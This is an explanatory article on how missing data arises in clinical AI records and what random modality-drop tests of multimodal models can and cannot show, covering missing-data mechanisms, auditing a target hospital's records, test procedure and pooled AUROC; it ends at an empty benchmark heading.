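# Random and structured missing data in tests of clinical AI: what random modality-drop tests can and cannot show

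## Missing data in clinical AI: the basic ideas

Clinical AI models estimate a patient's diagnosis or risk from hospital records, which are often incomplete. For example, a 71-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department short of breath may have an electrocardiogram (ECG), blood tests and a triage note on record, but no chest CT scan. The scanner may have broken down, the doctor may have examined her, found little wrong and seen no need for a scan, or she may have been too unstable to move. The record has the same gap in each case, but a clinician who knew the reason would draw different conclusions. A broken scanner is unrelated to her health, the doctor's decision suggests that she is fairly well, and her instability suggests that she is in danger.

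Evaluators often test how a model performs despite such gaps by deleting inputs at random from complete records. This imitates gaps caused by a broken scanner. How well it also covers gaps caused by a doctor's decision or a patient's instability depends on how the model handles an absent input and on why inputs go missing.

### How a model receives an absent input

A multimodal clinical model makes one prediction from several kinds of patient data, called modalities. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (Palo, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes one that detects an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray, an ECG and 50 laboratory values. A separate network for each modality, called an encoder, turns the input into a vector of 128 numbers. A fusion step combines these vectors, and a small final network turns the result into a probability. When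 an input is missing, the fusion step needs a rule for handling the gap.

The simplest rule is to fill the gap with a constant. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) lists a stream of zeros among the practical stand-ins, along with a masking token and a learned "null" vector. If the developer has rescaled each laboratory value so that its average is zero, the network cannot distinguish a missing result filled with zero from an average one. A learned "missing" token avoids this problem. It is a vector, one per modality, learned in training like the network's other weights. Training must then include records with gaps, which developers commonly create by dropping modalities at random (modality dropout).

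Other models leave the absent input out altogether. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, works on a sequence of tokens and can run on a shorter sequence, so the developer can remove the token or bar the network from attending to it (attention masking). Palo and colleagues get there by arithmetic. Each input in their model supplies a bell-shaped estimate of the patient's hidden state, with a precision Λₖ (one divided by the variance). The combined precision is

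Λ = Λ₀ + Σ wₖΛₖ,

where the sum runs over the inputs that are present, Λ₀ is a fixed starting value and wₖ is a learned weight between 0 and 1. An absent scan drops out of the sum, the combined estimate becomes less precise, and nobody has to invent a scan.

Imputation means estimating a missing value from other data, such as the average over the training patients, the last value on the patient's chart, or a prediction from the patient's other measurements. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values, runs the model on each and averages the results. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, compared such methods on data from a paediatric intensive care unit, covering 886 patients and 1,220 intubations. They built a complete synthetic dataset, made 300 incomplete versions of it and checked the imputed values against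 the true ones. Carrying the last observation forward gave the smallest error, ahead of a random-forest method that needs far more computing. This is plausible for an intensive care unit, where staff repeat most measurements every few hours, but carrying values forward cannot fill in a scan that the patient has never had.

A missingness indicator is an extra input that shows whether a value was observed. Developers usually also fill in the missing value. For example, the laboratory input of Palo and colleagues consists of 50 values and 50 indicators. Some algorithms need neither indicators nor filled-in values, including gradient-boosted trees, which Digitale and colleagues used for prediction. These trees can send missing values to whichever branch reduces the error most.

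The most thorough option is to fit pattern submodels, a separate model for each combination of available inputs, so that each model uses exactly the inputs its patients have. However, K inputs that can each be missing give up to 2ᴷ combinations, or 1,024 for ten inputs, and most hospitals have few patients in many of them. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026), which uses an index of bodily wear from chronic stress, had 16 combinations to fit, ranging from 243 patients in the largest to one in the smallest.

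Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, compared five of these methods (mean fill, multiple imputation, a learned token, a removed token, and mean fill with an indicator) by training the same small transformer with each. The task was to predict which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. In 307 patients with complete records, Kamalov hid every combination of four costly inputs (MRI, amyloid PET, spinal fluid and genotype) and measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. AUROC was between 0.881 and 0.897 for the five methods, against 0.907 to 0.916 on the complete records, and the differences between methods were within the confidence intervals. But Kamalov hid the inputs without regard to the patient,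 so an indicator could mark a value as a stand-in but gave no information about the patient's health. When substitutes replaced the missing inputs, a standard method for explaining predictions gave between 12% and 23% of the total credit to the missing inputs.

Naturally occurring gaps can affect a model differently from random ones. Mendes, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, compared attention masking with a placeholder value on cancer records whose clinical fields had natural gaps. For lung cancer, with clinical data alone, the placeholder reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies in the two outcome groups) of 66.0%, against 61.6% for masking. They suggest that the model used the pattern of gaps as a signal. For kidney cancer, masking scored higher, 81.3% to 79.1%. The results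 varied by several points between folds of the data, so neither comparison is strong evidence. When they deleted clinical fields at random, masking scored higher at every level of deletion, but they report that experiment for the kidney cohort, where masking already scored higher.

### Masks, patterns and what an absence can reveal

The mask is a list of zeros and ones that records which modalities one patient has. With K modalities, the mask is r = (r₁, …, r_K), where rₖ = 1 if modality k is present and 0 if it is absent. In the order ECG, blood tests, note, CT, the woman's mask is (1, 1, 1, 0). Mitra, McGough and colleagues (2023) use this convention in *Learning from data with structured missingness*. Others, including Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026) in *Prediction with Missing Data*, use 1 for a missing value, so it is worth checking the convention before reusing another group's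 code.

A missingness pattern is a combination of present and absent modalities, such as "everything except the CT". Four modalities allow 16 patterns, or 15 without the empty record. The missingness mechanism is the process that produces the masks. Mitra and colleagues stress the distinction because very different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. For example, the woman's mask is (1, 1, 1, 0) whether the scanner failed or she was too ill to travel.

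Catoire and colleagues show what this means for prediction, using a patient who may have a severe brain injury and a model that asks about blood-thinning drugs. A patient with a bad injury may be unable to report any medication. If Y is the outcome and x_obs stands for the values on record, a model can aim at either of two probabilities:

Pr(Y | x_obs) or Pr(Y | x_obs, r).

The left-hand probability does not depend on the mask, so a patient with no medication entry gets the average risk. The right-hand probability does depend on the mask, and the risk goes up because the entry is missing. When the two differ, absence is informative. The right-hand probability can be learned by a model with missingness indicators or by pattern submodels, which are separate models for each pattern of missing inputs. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume proved in 2020 that, given enough data, pattern submodels reach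 the best achievable prediction under any mechanism that removes inputs.

The presence of a value can also be informative, which makes a model depend on local testing habits. In *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health*, Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018) give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage that doctors commonly measure only when they suspect a heart attack. A model that treats those results as if doctors had ordered the tests at random would probably predict too many heart attacks in a hospital that measures troponin more routinely.

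### Rubin's three categories

The usual terms for missing-data mechanisms go back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which set out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes the gaps. Textbooks present the theory as three categories, as Stef van Buuren's does in its section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*. Let R be the masks of all patients, X the full data (including unrecorded values), X_obs the recorded part, and φ the parameters of the mechanism.

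Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the chance of a gap does not depend on anything about the patient: p(R | X, φ) = p(R | φ). Ghassemi and colleagues give the example of a power cut that wipes out a set of results for lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen.

Data are missing at random (MAR) if the chance that a value is missing depends only on recorded data: p(R | X, φ) = p(R | X_obs, φ). For example, nurses might measure lactate less often in patients with traumatic injury. If the record notes the trauma, the missing lactate values are MAR.

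Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance of a gap depends on something unrecorded, possibly the missing value itself. In that case, the formula does not simplify. Digitale and colleagues give the example of a clinician who does not order a lactate test because they expect a normal result.

How the woman's missing CT is classified depends heavily on what was recorded. If a breakdown unrelated to the patients caused the gap, it is MCAR. If the doctor's decision caused it, it is MAR when that decision was based on her recorded age and oxygen level, and MNAR when it was based on a bedside impression that nobody wrote down. If her instability caused it, good notes on her vital signs can make it MAR, while poor notes leave it MNAR. An analyst normally cannot tell MAR from MNAR using the data, because the values needed to distinguish them are missing.

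"Missing at random" (MAR) does not mean random in the everyday sense, and Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that statisticians had used the term inconsistently. Usage still varies. Digitale and colleagues, for instance, also count gaps as MCAR when they depend on recorded variables that the model includes, which most definitions would call MAR. A report is therefore more useful if it describes how the gaps arose as well as naming a category.

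### Structured missingness

Rubin's categories describe how the mask relates to the patient's data, but not how the mask's entries relate to each other. In hospitals, those relations are often strong. Mitra and colleagues use the term structured missingness for such non-random patterns across several variables.

When a doctor orders several tests together, the results are present or missing together. In Kamalov's data, 382 of the 763 participants in the wider research cohort had no amyloid PET scan and 232 had no spinal fluid sample. If the two gaps had been independent, about 116 people would have lacked both, but 166 lacked exactly that pair. Kamalov gives the same reasons for gaps in either test: study phase, site and consent. This is a serious problem for a model because an input that could have made up for the missing one tends to be missing too.

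Missing values also cluster in time. A faulty device loses every measurement after it fails, and a patient who misses one clinic visit is more likely to miss the next. In *A Complete Characterisation of Structured Missingness*, Jackson, Mitra and colleagues (2023) point out that this can happen even under MCAR, for example when the missed visits have nothing to do with the patients' health. They therefore split each of Rubin's categories into unstructured and structured versions. They also distinguish weak structure, where one missing value makes another more likely, from strong structure, where it makes the other certain.

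Missingness is typically certain when it affects a whole site. When researchers link records from several hospitals and one of them does not offer a test, every patient there lacks it. Mitra and colleagues describe a cancer database in which one patient's genetic test may cover 400 genes and another's 150, which leaves blocks of empty cells. They also describe a clinic that tests everyone under 85 and nobody older. An analyst who kept only the complete cases, the patients with every value on record, would lose everyone above that age. *Bernoulli amputation* (2024) bases its definition of structured missingness on two notions: gaps that influence other gaps in the same record, and blocks of data that are almost surely missing or almost surely present.

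### Two common tests

A random-drop test deletes each modality from each test record independently with a fixed probability p, regardless of the patient, and scores the model on what remains. Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran this type of test in *MuteBench* on nine clinical and physiological datasets, with p set to 20% and 50%, and always left at least one input.

A corruption sweep keeps the input but degrades it with increasingly severe noise, blur or gaps. Palo and colleagues blurred X-rays, added noise to ECGs and mixed random numbers into laboratory values, corrupting one modality at a time at three levels of severity.

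A random-drop test changes the mask r without regard to the patient, while a corruption sweep leaves r alone and changes the values. In Jackson and colleagues' scheme, independent deletion at a fixed rate is the unstructured form of MCAR, only one of the many mechanisms they describe. Still, *No Modality Left Behind* (2025) deletes modalities at random from a complete medical dataset "to simulate real-world missing data". *A Flow Model with Low-Rank Transformers for Incomplete Multimodal Survival Analysis* (2025), by contrast, describes gaps in real care as rarely random and frequently dependent on clinical context and resources. Random deletion is a reasonable simulation of a scanner breaking down. It is less faithful to cases where the doctor did not order a scan or the patient was too unstable to have one, because it removes scans from patients whose doctors ordered them and who were well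 enough to have them.

Someone who buys or approves a clinical model wants to know how it will perform at a target hospital, meaning a particular place, time and point in care. For example, they may want to know whether the model will stay accurate there for patients who have no chest CT. The question is which claims of this kind a random-drop score and a corruption sweep can each support.

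## Finding out why data are missing in the target hospital

How well a random-drop score predicts performance at a target hospital depends on which inputs are missing there, for which patients and why. An evaluator can learn much of this before running any model by auditing the hospital's records. The evaluator first fixes the moment of prediction, counts the missingness patterns and measures which inputs go missing together. The evaluator then compares outcomes and severity across patterns, and repeats the comparison by site, shift and patient group. Finally, the evaluator asks clinicians and data engineers why the inputs are missing.

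### Fixing the moment of prediction

Whether an input is missing depends on when the model runs. If a nurse draws a blood culture at 09:00 and the laboratory reports it two days later, a model that runs at noon on the first day has no culture result, although the record will contain one a week later. The auditor therefore writes down exactly when the model will run, for example one hour after arrival or at 06:00 each day in intensive care, and counts an input as present only if it had reached the model's data feed by then. For a laboratory test, the relevant time is when the laboratory filed the result. An extract that holds only the time of the blood draw makes records look more complete than they were when the model ran.

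Research datasets can fall short of this standard. In *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness*, Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025) used MIMIC-IV, a large public collection of de-identified hospital records from Boston, to predict what happened to patients after they went home. They accepted discharge summaries dated up to 24 hours after discharge, to allow for late paperwork, and they describe their inputs as retrospective for that reason. A model run at the moment of discharge would have fewer summaries.

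Palo and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their second dataset, which they used to predict death within 48 hours. Each of its 45,036 records starts from a chest X-ray, and they could not guarantee that every other feature dated from before the prediction. They therefore treat the results as a benchmark, not as a trial of the model in use. The dataset also cannot show how often X-rays are missing, because every record starts from one.

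If a prediction is made too soon before the outcome, the input tests may already be part of diagnosing it. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) used routine blood tests to predict complications in 3,905 Munich patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer. Excluding complications recorded within 90 days of the input period lowered AUROC for bacterial infections by 0.062 but hardly changed AUROC for death. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* kept admission tests out of the inputs by using only measurements taken at least one day before a patient's first hospital admission.

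### Counting the patterns

Once the moment is fixed, the auditor builds one mask per patient and counts the patients with each pattern. The count should include everyone for whom the model would run, even patients with almost no data. Liang and colleagues did this for 20,000 adults who left hospital alive after their first recorded admission. All of them had structured data, such as diagnoses, laboratory values and medications. The table gives the counts for the other three inputs and two outcomes.

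| Inputs present besides structured data | Patients | Readmitted within 30 days | In intensive care within 90 days of discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,734 | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| Radiology report | 2,222 | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Discharge summary | 2,468 | 12.7% | 2.6% |
| Discharge summary and radiology report | 9,209 | 14.4% | 4.6% |
| Chest X-ray | 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Chest X-ray and radiology report | 69 | 11.6% | 1.4% |
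| Chest X-ray and discharge summary | 0 | – | – |
| All three | 1,293 | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| All patients | 20,000 | 13.7% | 3.4% |

In this cohort, 35.15% of patients had no eligible discharge summary and only 6.5% had all four inputs, so a test on complete cases would leave out more than nine patients in ten. The evaluator can also use these counts to find patterns that are too rare to score. Only 16 patients in the test set had an X-ray and a radiology report but no discharge summary. The model's AUROC for readmission in that group was 0.250, far worse than guessing, but with so few patients that figure is mostly due to chance.

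The auditor can also check whether the inputs go missing independently. If they did, at the rates in this cohort, about 570 patients would have all four inputs and about 2,360 would have structured data alone. The actual counts are 1,293 and 4,734, roughly twice as many. A random-drop test would therefore produce too few of both kinds of record, even if the evaluator matched each input's deletion rate to this cohort.

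### Measuring which inputs go missing together

The phi coefficient is a standard measure for a pair of inputs. It is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones. For inputs A and B,

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(a₁a₀b₁b₀),

where n₁₁ patients have both inputs, n₀₀ have neither, n₁₀ have only A and n₀₁ have only B. Under the root, a₁ and a₀ are the numbers of patients with and without A, and b₁ and b₀ are the same for B. A value of 1 means that the two are always present or absent together, and 0 means that their gaps are unrelated.

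In *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019) calculated phi for 36 laboratory tests in intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the same Boston database. They found seven groups of tests with a phi of at least 0.95, including four liver tests and three blood-gas values. Deleting one test from such a group and keeping the others creates a record that this hospital almost never produces.

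Phi can be low even when patients who have one modality almost always have another. In the table above, 1,362 of the 1,367 patients with a chest X-ray (99.6%) also had a radiology report, as one would expect, since radiologists write a report on each X-ray. But phi is only about 0.20, because only 10.6% of patients with a report had an X-ray image in the data. Calculating both shares for each pair of modalities therefore helps to find dependence that phi can understate.

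### Comparing outcomes and severity across patterns

Of the patients with all four inputs, 20.7% returned to hospital within 30 days and 7.1% later went to intensive care, compared with 13.3% and 3.2% of the rest. Liang and colleagues take this as a reason to build a model that uses the pattern of missing inputs as a signal. However, more data did not always mean higher risk. Patients with structured data alone returned more often (13.4%) than those who also had a radiology report (8.7%).

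The gap between full and incomplete records also has more than one cause. The images come from MIMIC-CXR, a separate collection covering patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, while the admissions span 2008 to 2019. A patient without an image may never have had an X-ray, or may have had one in 2018, after the collection period. Patients with images also came through the emergency department, which may be associated with a higher risk of return.

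To compare severity, the auditor needs a measure that does not depend on how much data the record holds. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, used the ASA class, a rating of a patient's overall health by an anaesthesia provider, who can examine the patient and ask for more tests. For 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia at three New York hospitals, they counted the days with laboratory results in the year before the anaesthesia. Patients in class 4, whose disease is a constant threat to life, had 5.05 times as many such days as healthy patients in class 1, after adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and other factors. They had 6.85 times as many days with medication orders.

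The 1,802 living organ donors and women with uncomplicated pregnancies in the sample were a clear exception to this pattern. Almost all were fairly healthy, yet they averaged 6.5 days with laboratory results, compared with 3.4 for everyone else, because donor assessment and antenatal care include routine tests. A rule that includes only patients with plenty of data will therefore usually select sicker patients, but it may not in a maternity unit.

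The link between testing and illness can also change from day to day. Guillen-Ramirez, Sanchez-Taltavull and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning*, studied 64,978 operations at Bern University Hospital, 19.46% of which had a bacterial infection. They modelled whether doctors had ordered a given blood test on each day after surgery, adjusting for what was known before and during the operation. For C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation, the odds ratio rose steadily from the day of surgery to 6.06 on day 7, meaning that the odds of having a CRP test that day were about six times as high for patients with an infection as for the others. A missing CRP is therefore much stronger evidence against infection a week after surgery than on the first day. The study identified infections from discharge codes,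 which do not date them, so some of the day 7 tests were probably follow-ups of infections that doctors had already found.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, made the broadest comparison, covering 272 laboratory tests in 669,452 patients who attended two Boston hospitals in 2005–06. For 233 of the tests (86%), having had the test at all was associated with whether a patient was alive three years later, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely for 22, including cholesterol tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

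They then compared each test's result with its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test). Among the 174 tests for which the result or the timing improved the prediction, timing did better in 118 (68%). The comparison included only patients who had the test, so it covers when doctors test but not whether they do. The models were deliberately simple and used one type of test at a time.

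Where testing follows a regular schedule, test results may matter more than the pattern of testing. Lübberstedt and colleagues, whose cancer patients had blood tests at nearly every visit, gave one model only the number and spacing of the test days. Its average AUROC was 0.649, against 0.734 for the full model. An auditor can run a similar check at the target hospital by training a small model on the masks alone. When Sharafoddini and colleagues did this with a logistic regression, AUROC for death within 30 days of leaving intensive care reached 0.684. A score well above 0.5 means that the masks carry information about the outcome, which random deletion would not reproduce.

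### Repeating the audit by site, shift and patient group

Hospital-wide averages can hide large differences. In the Boston data, 85.4% of patients with a normal white-cell count at 4 am survived three years. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when their count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Night-shift and day-shift records that both include a blood count therefore have the same mask but come from very different patients.

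Time since admission also matters. Sharafoddini and colleagues used a statistical method to select the best predictors of death from test results and missingness indicators. The indicators made up a little under half of the selected predictors on the first day in intensive care and more than 60% on the third. The researchers suggest that staff run much the same tests on everyone on the first day, then become more selective as each patient's condition becomes clear.

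Testing rates can differ even more between patient groups than between shifts. Zhang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments*, analysed 13,115 adult visits to US emergency departments in 2021. Staff ordered at least one of 20 common laboratory tests in 59.3% of visits, and the rate did not differ significantly by arrival time. But it was 75% for patients who came by ambulance and 32% for those with an injury. It was 72% for patients on Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers older people, and 49% for the uninsured. Age explains at least part of that last difference, so an auditor would need to compare patients of similar age and condition before concluding that care was unequal.

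The same breakdown by hospital and department often reveals local rules. Guillen-Ramirez and colleagues could estimate missing values for some tests better in some surgical departments than in others, possibly because of internal protocols.

### Asking for the reasons

Counts can show that an input is missing more often at night or in healthier patients, but the people who do the work usually know why. *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* describes how HIV clinics, data scientists and public health departments handle records. Some clinicians were uncomfortable asking patients about their social circumstances, and they recorded the answers in different ways. A count of empty fields would not have revealed that discomfort. Staff at later stages received data that were late, incomplete or not standardised. A practical method is to draw a few dozen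 records from each common pattern and have a clinician and a data engineer write down the reason for each gap.

Many of these reasons fall under the phrase "withheld by clinical workflow", which is best reserved for cases where the model lacks an input at the moment of prediction because of a step in how the hospital delivers or records care, such as a decision, a rule, a queue or an access right. The phrase does not imply that anyone hid the data. The value may not exist because no one ordered the test, it may arrive later, or it may be stored in a system that the model cannot read. A detached ECG lead is outside this definition because staff meant to collect the signal and the equipment failed.

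If nobody ordered the test, there is no value to recover, though its absence may mean the doctor expected a normal result. *Missingness as Stability* (Fleming, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2019) found that clotting times in 8,983 intensive care patients on the blood thinner heparin were steadier when certain other tests were missing. The median change was 27.1 seconds when a second clotting test was absent and 35.4 seconds when it was present. But a missing test does not always mean good health, because doctors may also stop testing a dying patient when the results would not change the treatment.

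Some tests are done only after an earlier finding. For example, many laboratories measure free thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, only if a screening test is abnormal, and in low-risk patients doctors commonly request a CT scan for a clot in the lung only after a raised D-dimer blood test. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* lists insurance approval among the barriers to data collection, and this can work in a similar way. The later test therefore rarely appears in the data unless the earlier result passed a threshold. If the earlier result is on record and fully determines the decision, the later test is missing at random (MAR). Random deletion breaks this pattern, for instance by removing the D-dimer result and leaving the scan it justified.

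Doctors order some tests together as a panel. As Lübberstedt and colleagues point out, a sodium value shows that someone ordered a metabolic panel, not that they suspected low sodium. The auditor should therefore give each panel one entry in the mask. Protocols also lead doctors to order tests from different panels together. At Stanford Hospital, for example, the standard protocol for monitoring heparin pairs two clotting tests.

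A pending result leaves an order with no value, so the audit needs the order table as well as the results table. Some apparent gaps come only from how analysts arrange the data. Fleming and colleagues describe a table with one row for every four hours. The column for a test that staff run every 24 hours will be empty in most rows.

When a patient is unstable, staff may skip some measurements and take others more often. In the US emergency data, the pain score was missing in 38.3% of visits. It was missing more often when patients arrived by ambulance, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to staff putting urgent care before paperwork. But staff measured temperature, pulse and oxygen more often in sicker patients. Data are also missing because patients are transferred or discharged. The intensive care cohort of Sharafoddini and colleagues shrank from 32,618 patients on the first day to 13,670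 on the third, largely because patients had left. A patient who has left the unit by the third day has no third-day lactate, so the auditor should count only patients still on the unit.

Device failure can remove a whole signal or only a stretch of it. Zheng and colleagues list detached leads, lost contact and transmission errors among the causes. Such gaps usually start abruptly, and investigators can confirm them from equipment logs. The gaps are not always random, since a confused or restless patient is more likely to pull off a lead.

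A test result can be missing because the patient was tested elsewhere and the result is in another institution's system. The allostatic load study included measurements from patients' previous institutions for up to three years before their first visit. Without these records, a patient who has just moved to the area can look like one who never needed a test. The problem is likely to be greatest in specialist centres, which take many referrals, as Rusanov and colleagues note of their own hospitals.

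Finally, records may exist in the hospital but not reach the model or the research extract. Agniel and colleagues removed all HIV-related tests from their dataset for privacy reasons, and the images missing from MIMIC-CXR after 2016 are another example. Doctors may write a note hours before they sign it, and some systems release only signed notes. The audit should compare the extract with the live data feed, because an input can be missing from one and present in the other.

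### What the audit cannot settle

An audit can provide good evidence against MCAR, for instance by showing that gaps are more common in younger or healthier patients, but it cannot tell MAR from MNAR. Suppose that 100 patients look the same on record, and that doctors measure lactate in 60 and find it high in 12. The hospital's database doesn't show how many of the other 40 have high lactate. If 8 do, the share is 20% in both groups, as it would be under MAR. If only one does, the doctors probably skipped patients who looked well in ways that nobody wrote down, which would be MNAR.

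Researchers nevertheless draw firm and opposite conclusions from such data. Guillen-Ramirez and colleagues read the link between CRP tests and infection as support for MNAR, but they adjusted only for data from before and during surgery. If doctors ordered the CRP test because nurses had charted a fever, the gaps could be MAR once the model includes temperature. Zhang and colleagues found that gaps in their emergency data were associated with ambulance arrival and other signs of severity, and concluded that MAR was plausible. But the gaps could also depend on something unrecorded, such as a patient's appearance on arrival.

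New data can settle the question for some inputs. For example, a laboratory could measure certain markers in leftover blood from a random sample of patients whose doctors had not ordered the test, and compare the results with those of similar patients who were tested. This is rarely possible for a scan that was never done. In that case, the evaluator can write down both assumptions and run the later tests, including those that copy the hospital's real masks, under each.

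## Running a random modality-drop test and reading its result

The audit describes which inputs are missing at the target hospital, for which patients, and why. A random-drop test uses none of that information, but the evaluator controls the deletion and can therefore state exactly what the score measures.

### The procedure

Test patients should be people whose records the developers did not use for training or tuning. They should also have every input on record, because an evaluator cannot delete a scan that the patient never had. Requiring complete records can exclude most of a hospital's patients, as it would in the cohort of Liang and colleagues. Evaluators can instead keep incomplete records and delete from whatever inputs they contain. *PAMF* (Kan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of a model that reconstructs missing signals, defines its deletion rule this way. The score then reflects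 both real and artificial gaps, so the evaluator should report results for the complete cases separately.

No person should appear in both the training and the test data. Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, re-ran the AUG method, which had outperformed many others on a dataset of acted emotions. The original comparison had the same actors in both sets and used the test set to choose the final model. Once the researchers separated the actors and tuned all methods the same way, a simple baseline matched or beat AUG.

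To draw the masks, the evaluator then generates a random number between 0 and 1 for each input of each patient and deletes the input if the number is below p. Kan and colleagues start the random number generator from a fixed seed and the record's identifier, so the same record always gets the same mask. Every model is therefore tested with identical masks, and a difference between two models cannot arise because one lost the X-ray and the other lost the ECG. Keeping the same random numbers as p rises also helps, because every input missing at 20% is then still missing at 50%, which makes the curve smoother.

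Random deletion sometimes removes every input from a record. The evaluator can then draw again, restore one input, or score the empty record, which shows what the model predicts with no input. Kan and colleagues restore one input, chosen at random. The choice matters most when there are few inputs. With two inputs and a drop probability of 0.5, a quarter of the records come out empty, and restoring one input in each lowers the actual deletion rate from 50% to 37.5%.

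Next, the evaluator repeats the test at several values of p, starting from zero. The highest value should be at least the worst rate of missing inputs found in the audit.

The final step is to put an interval around each score that accounts for two sources of random variation. Retraining a model with a new random seed gives slightly different weights, and testing on a different sample of patients would give different errors. *No Modality Left Behind* measured the first source well by training each model 30 times, but its test set had only 36 patients. At that size, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 46% runs from about 30% to 62%, however often the developers retrain.

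The bootstrap measures the second source. The evaluator draws patients from the test set with replacement to form a new test set of the same size, keeping each patient's records together, then scores the model on it and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the scores is the interval. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did this 1,000 times for each score. To compare two models, they resampled the difference between them, which is more precise because both models answered the same questions. Only 21% of the recent multimodal methods that Rheude and colleagues surveyed were reported with error bars, and none with a significance test.

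### What the score measures

Suppose that the model has K inputs and that a pattern r leaves out m of them. The random-drop score at rate p is

S(p) = Σᵣ wₚ(r) L(r), with wₚ(r) = pᵐ(1 − p)ᴷ⁻ᵐ.

The sum runs over all 2ᴷ patterns. The weight wₚ(r) is the chance of drawing pattern r, and L(r) is the model's mean loss when every test patient has that pattern. The loss can be any per-patient error, such as the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

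The test assigns masks without regard to the patient, so L(r) is an average over the same people for every pattern. In a hospital, people with one pattern of missing data differ from those with another, which is the main reason the score may not carry over there (see the next section).

The table gives the weights for three inputs, such as the X-ray, ECG and laboratory values in the model of Palo and colleagues.

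| Inputs missing | Number of patterns | Chance of each pattern, p = 0.2 | Total chance, p = 0.2 | Total chance, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.125 |
| One | 3 | 0.128 | 0.384 | 0.375 |
| Two | 3 | 0.032 | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| All three | 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.125 |

At p = 0.2, more than half of the score's weight is on complete records, so a serious weakness can look mild. Suppose a model's loss doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 whenever the X-ray is missing, and other missing data doesn't affect it. The X-ray is missing in a fifth of the records, so the score is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12.

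A curve of S(p) against p does not show which missing input caused the drop in performance. All patterns with the same number of missing inputs have the same weight, so the curve depends only on the average drop for each number. A model that fails without the X-ray and a model that fails without the laboratory values can have identical curves.

With few inputs, it is better to run the model on all test patients under every pattern and report each L(r). Three inputs need only seven runs per patient, or eight with the empty record. This removes the randomness from the masks, and the formula then gives the score at any p without further runs.

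*No Modality Left Behind* provides an example of such a list. Its main model, which generates a separate set of network weights for each mask, sorted brain cancer patients into three survival groups using up to four types of MRI scan. The researchers scored seven combinations of scans. Balanced accuracy was 0.47 with T1, T2 and FLAIR scans, 0.41 when a contrast-enhanced T1 scan replaced FLAIR, and 0.46 with all four. This suggests that FLAIR mattered more than the contrast scan, although 36 patients are too few to be sure.

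### Why pooled AUROC behaves differently

Many evaluators report one AUROC for all the test records together. This pooled AUROC is not a weighted mean of the AUROCs of the patterns, because AUROC describes pairs of patients. Kan and colleagues write it as

AUROC = (1 / |P||N|) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(sᵢ > sⱼ),

where i runs over the patients with the outcome (the set P), j runs over those without it (the set N), s is the model's score, and 1(sᵢ > sⱼ) equals one if patient i has the higher score and zero otherwise. The two patients in a pair can have different patterns. With three inputs and p = 0.2, the chance that they share a pattern is the sum of the squared weights, about 31%. The other 69% of the pairs compare, for example, a patient who lacks the X-ray with one who lacks nothing.

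Pooled AUROC can be lower than the AUROC within each missingness pattern if the model's scores shift when a modality is absent. Suppose half of the records lack the X-ray. When the X-ray is present, the model gives a score of 0.9 to every patient with the disease and 0.6 to every patient without the disease. When the X-ray is absent, the scores are 0.4 and 0.1. AUROC is 1 within each pattern, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75 because sick patients with no X-ray (0.4) rank below healthy patients with one (0.6).

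Pooling can also raise the AUROC. Suppose instead that the model scores everyone 0.5 when the X-ray is absent, and scores the sick 0.9 and the healthy 0.1 when it is present. The AUROC is 0.5 without the X-ray and 1 with it, so the mean is 0.75. The pooled AUROC is 0.875 (counting ties as half), because sick patients with an X-ray rank above everyone without one, and healthy patients with an X-ray rank below them.

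The evaluator should therefore report an AUROC for each pattern and use a mean loss for the overall figure. The pooled AUROC is still useful if the hospital will apply one alarm threshold to all patients. In the first example, a single threshold would either miss sick patients without an X-ray or raise false alarms for healthy patients with one, and the separate AUROCs would not show this.

### A benchmark of six models on nine datasets

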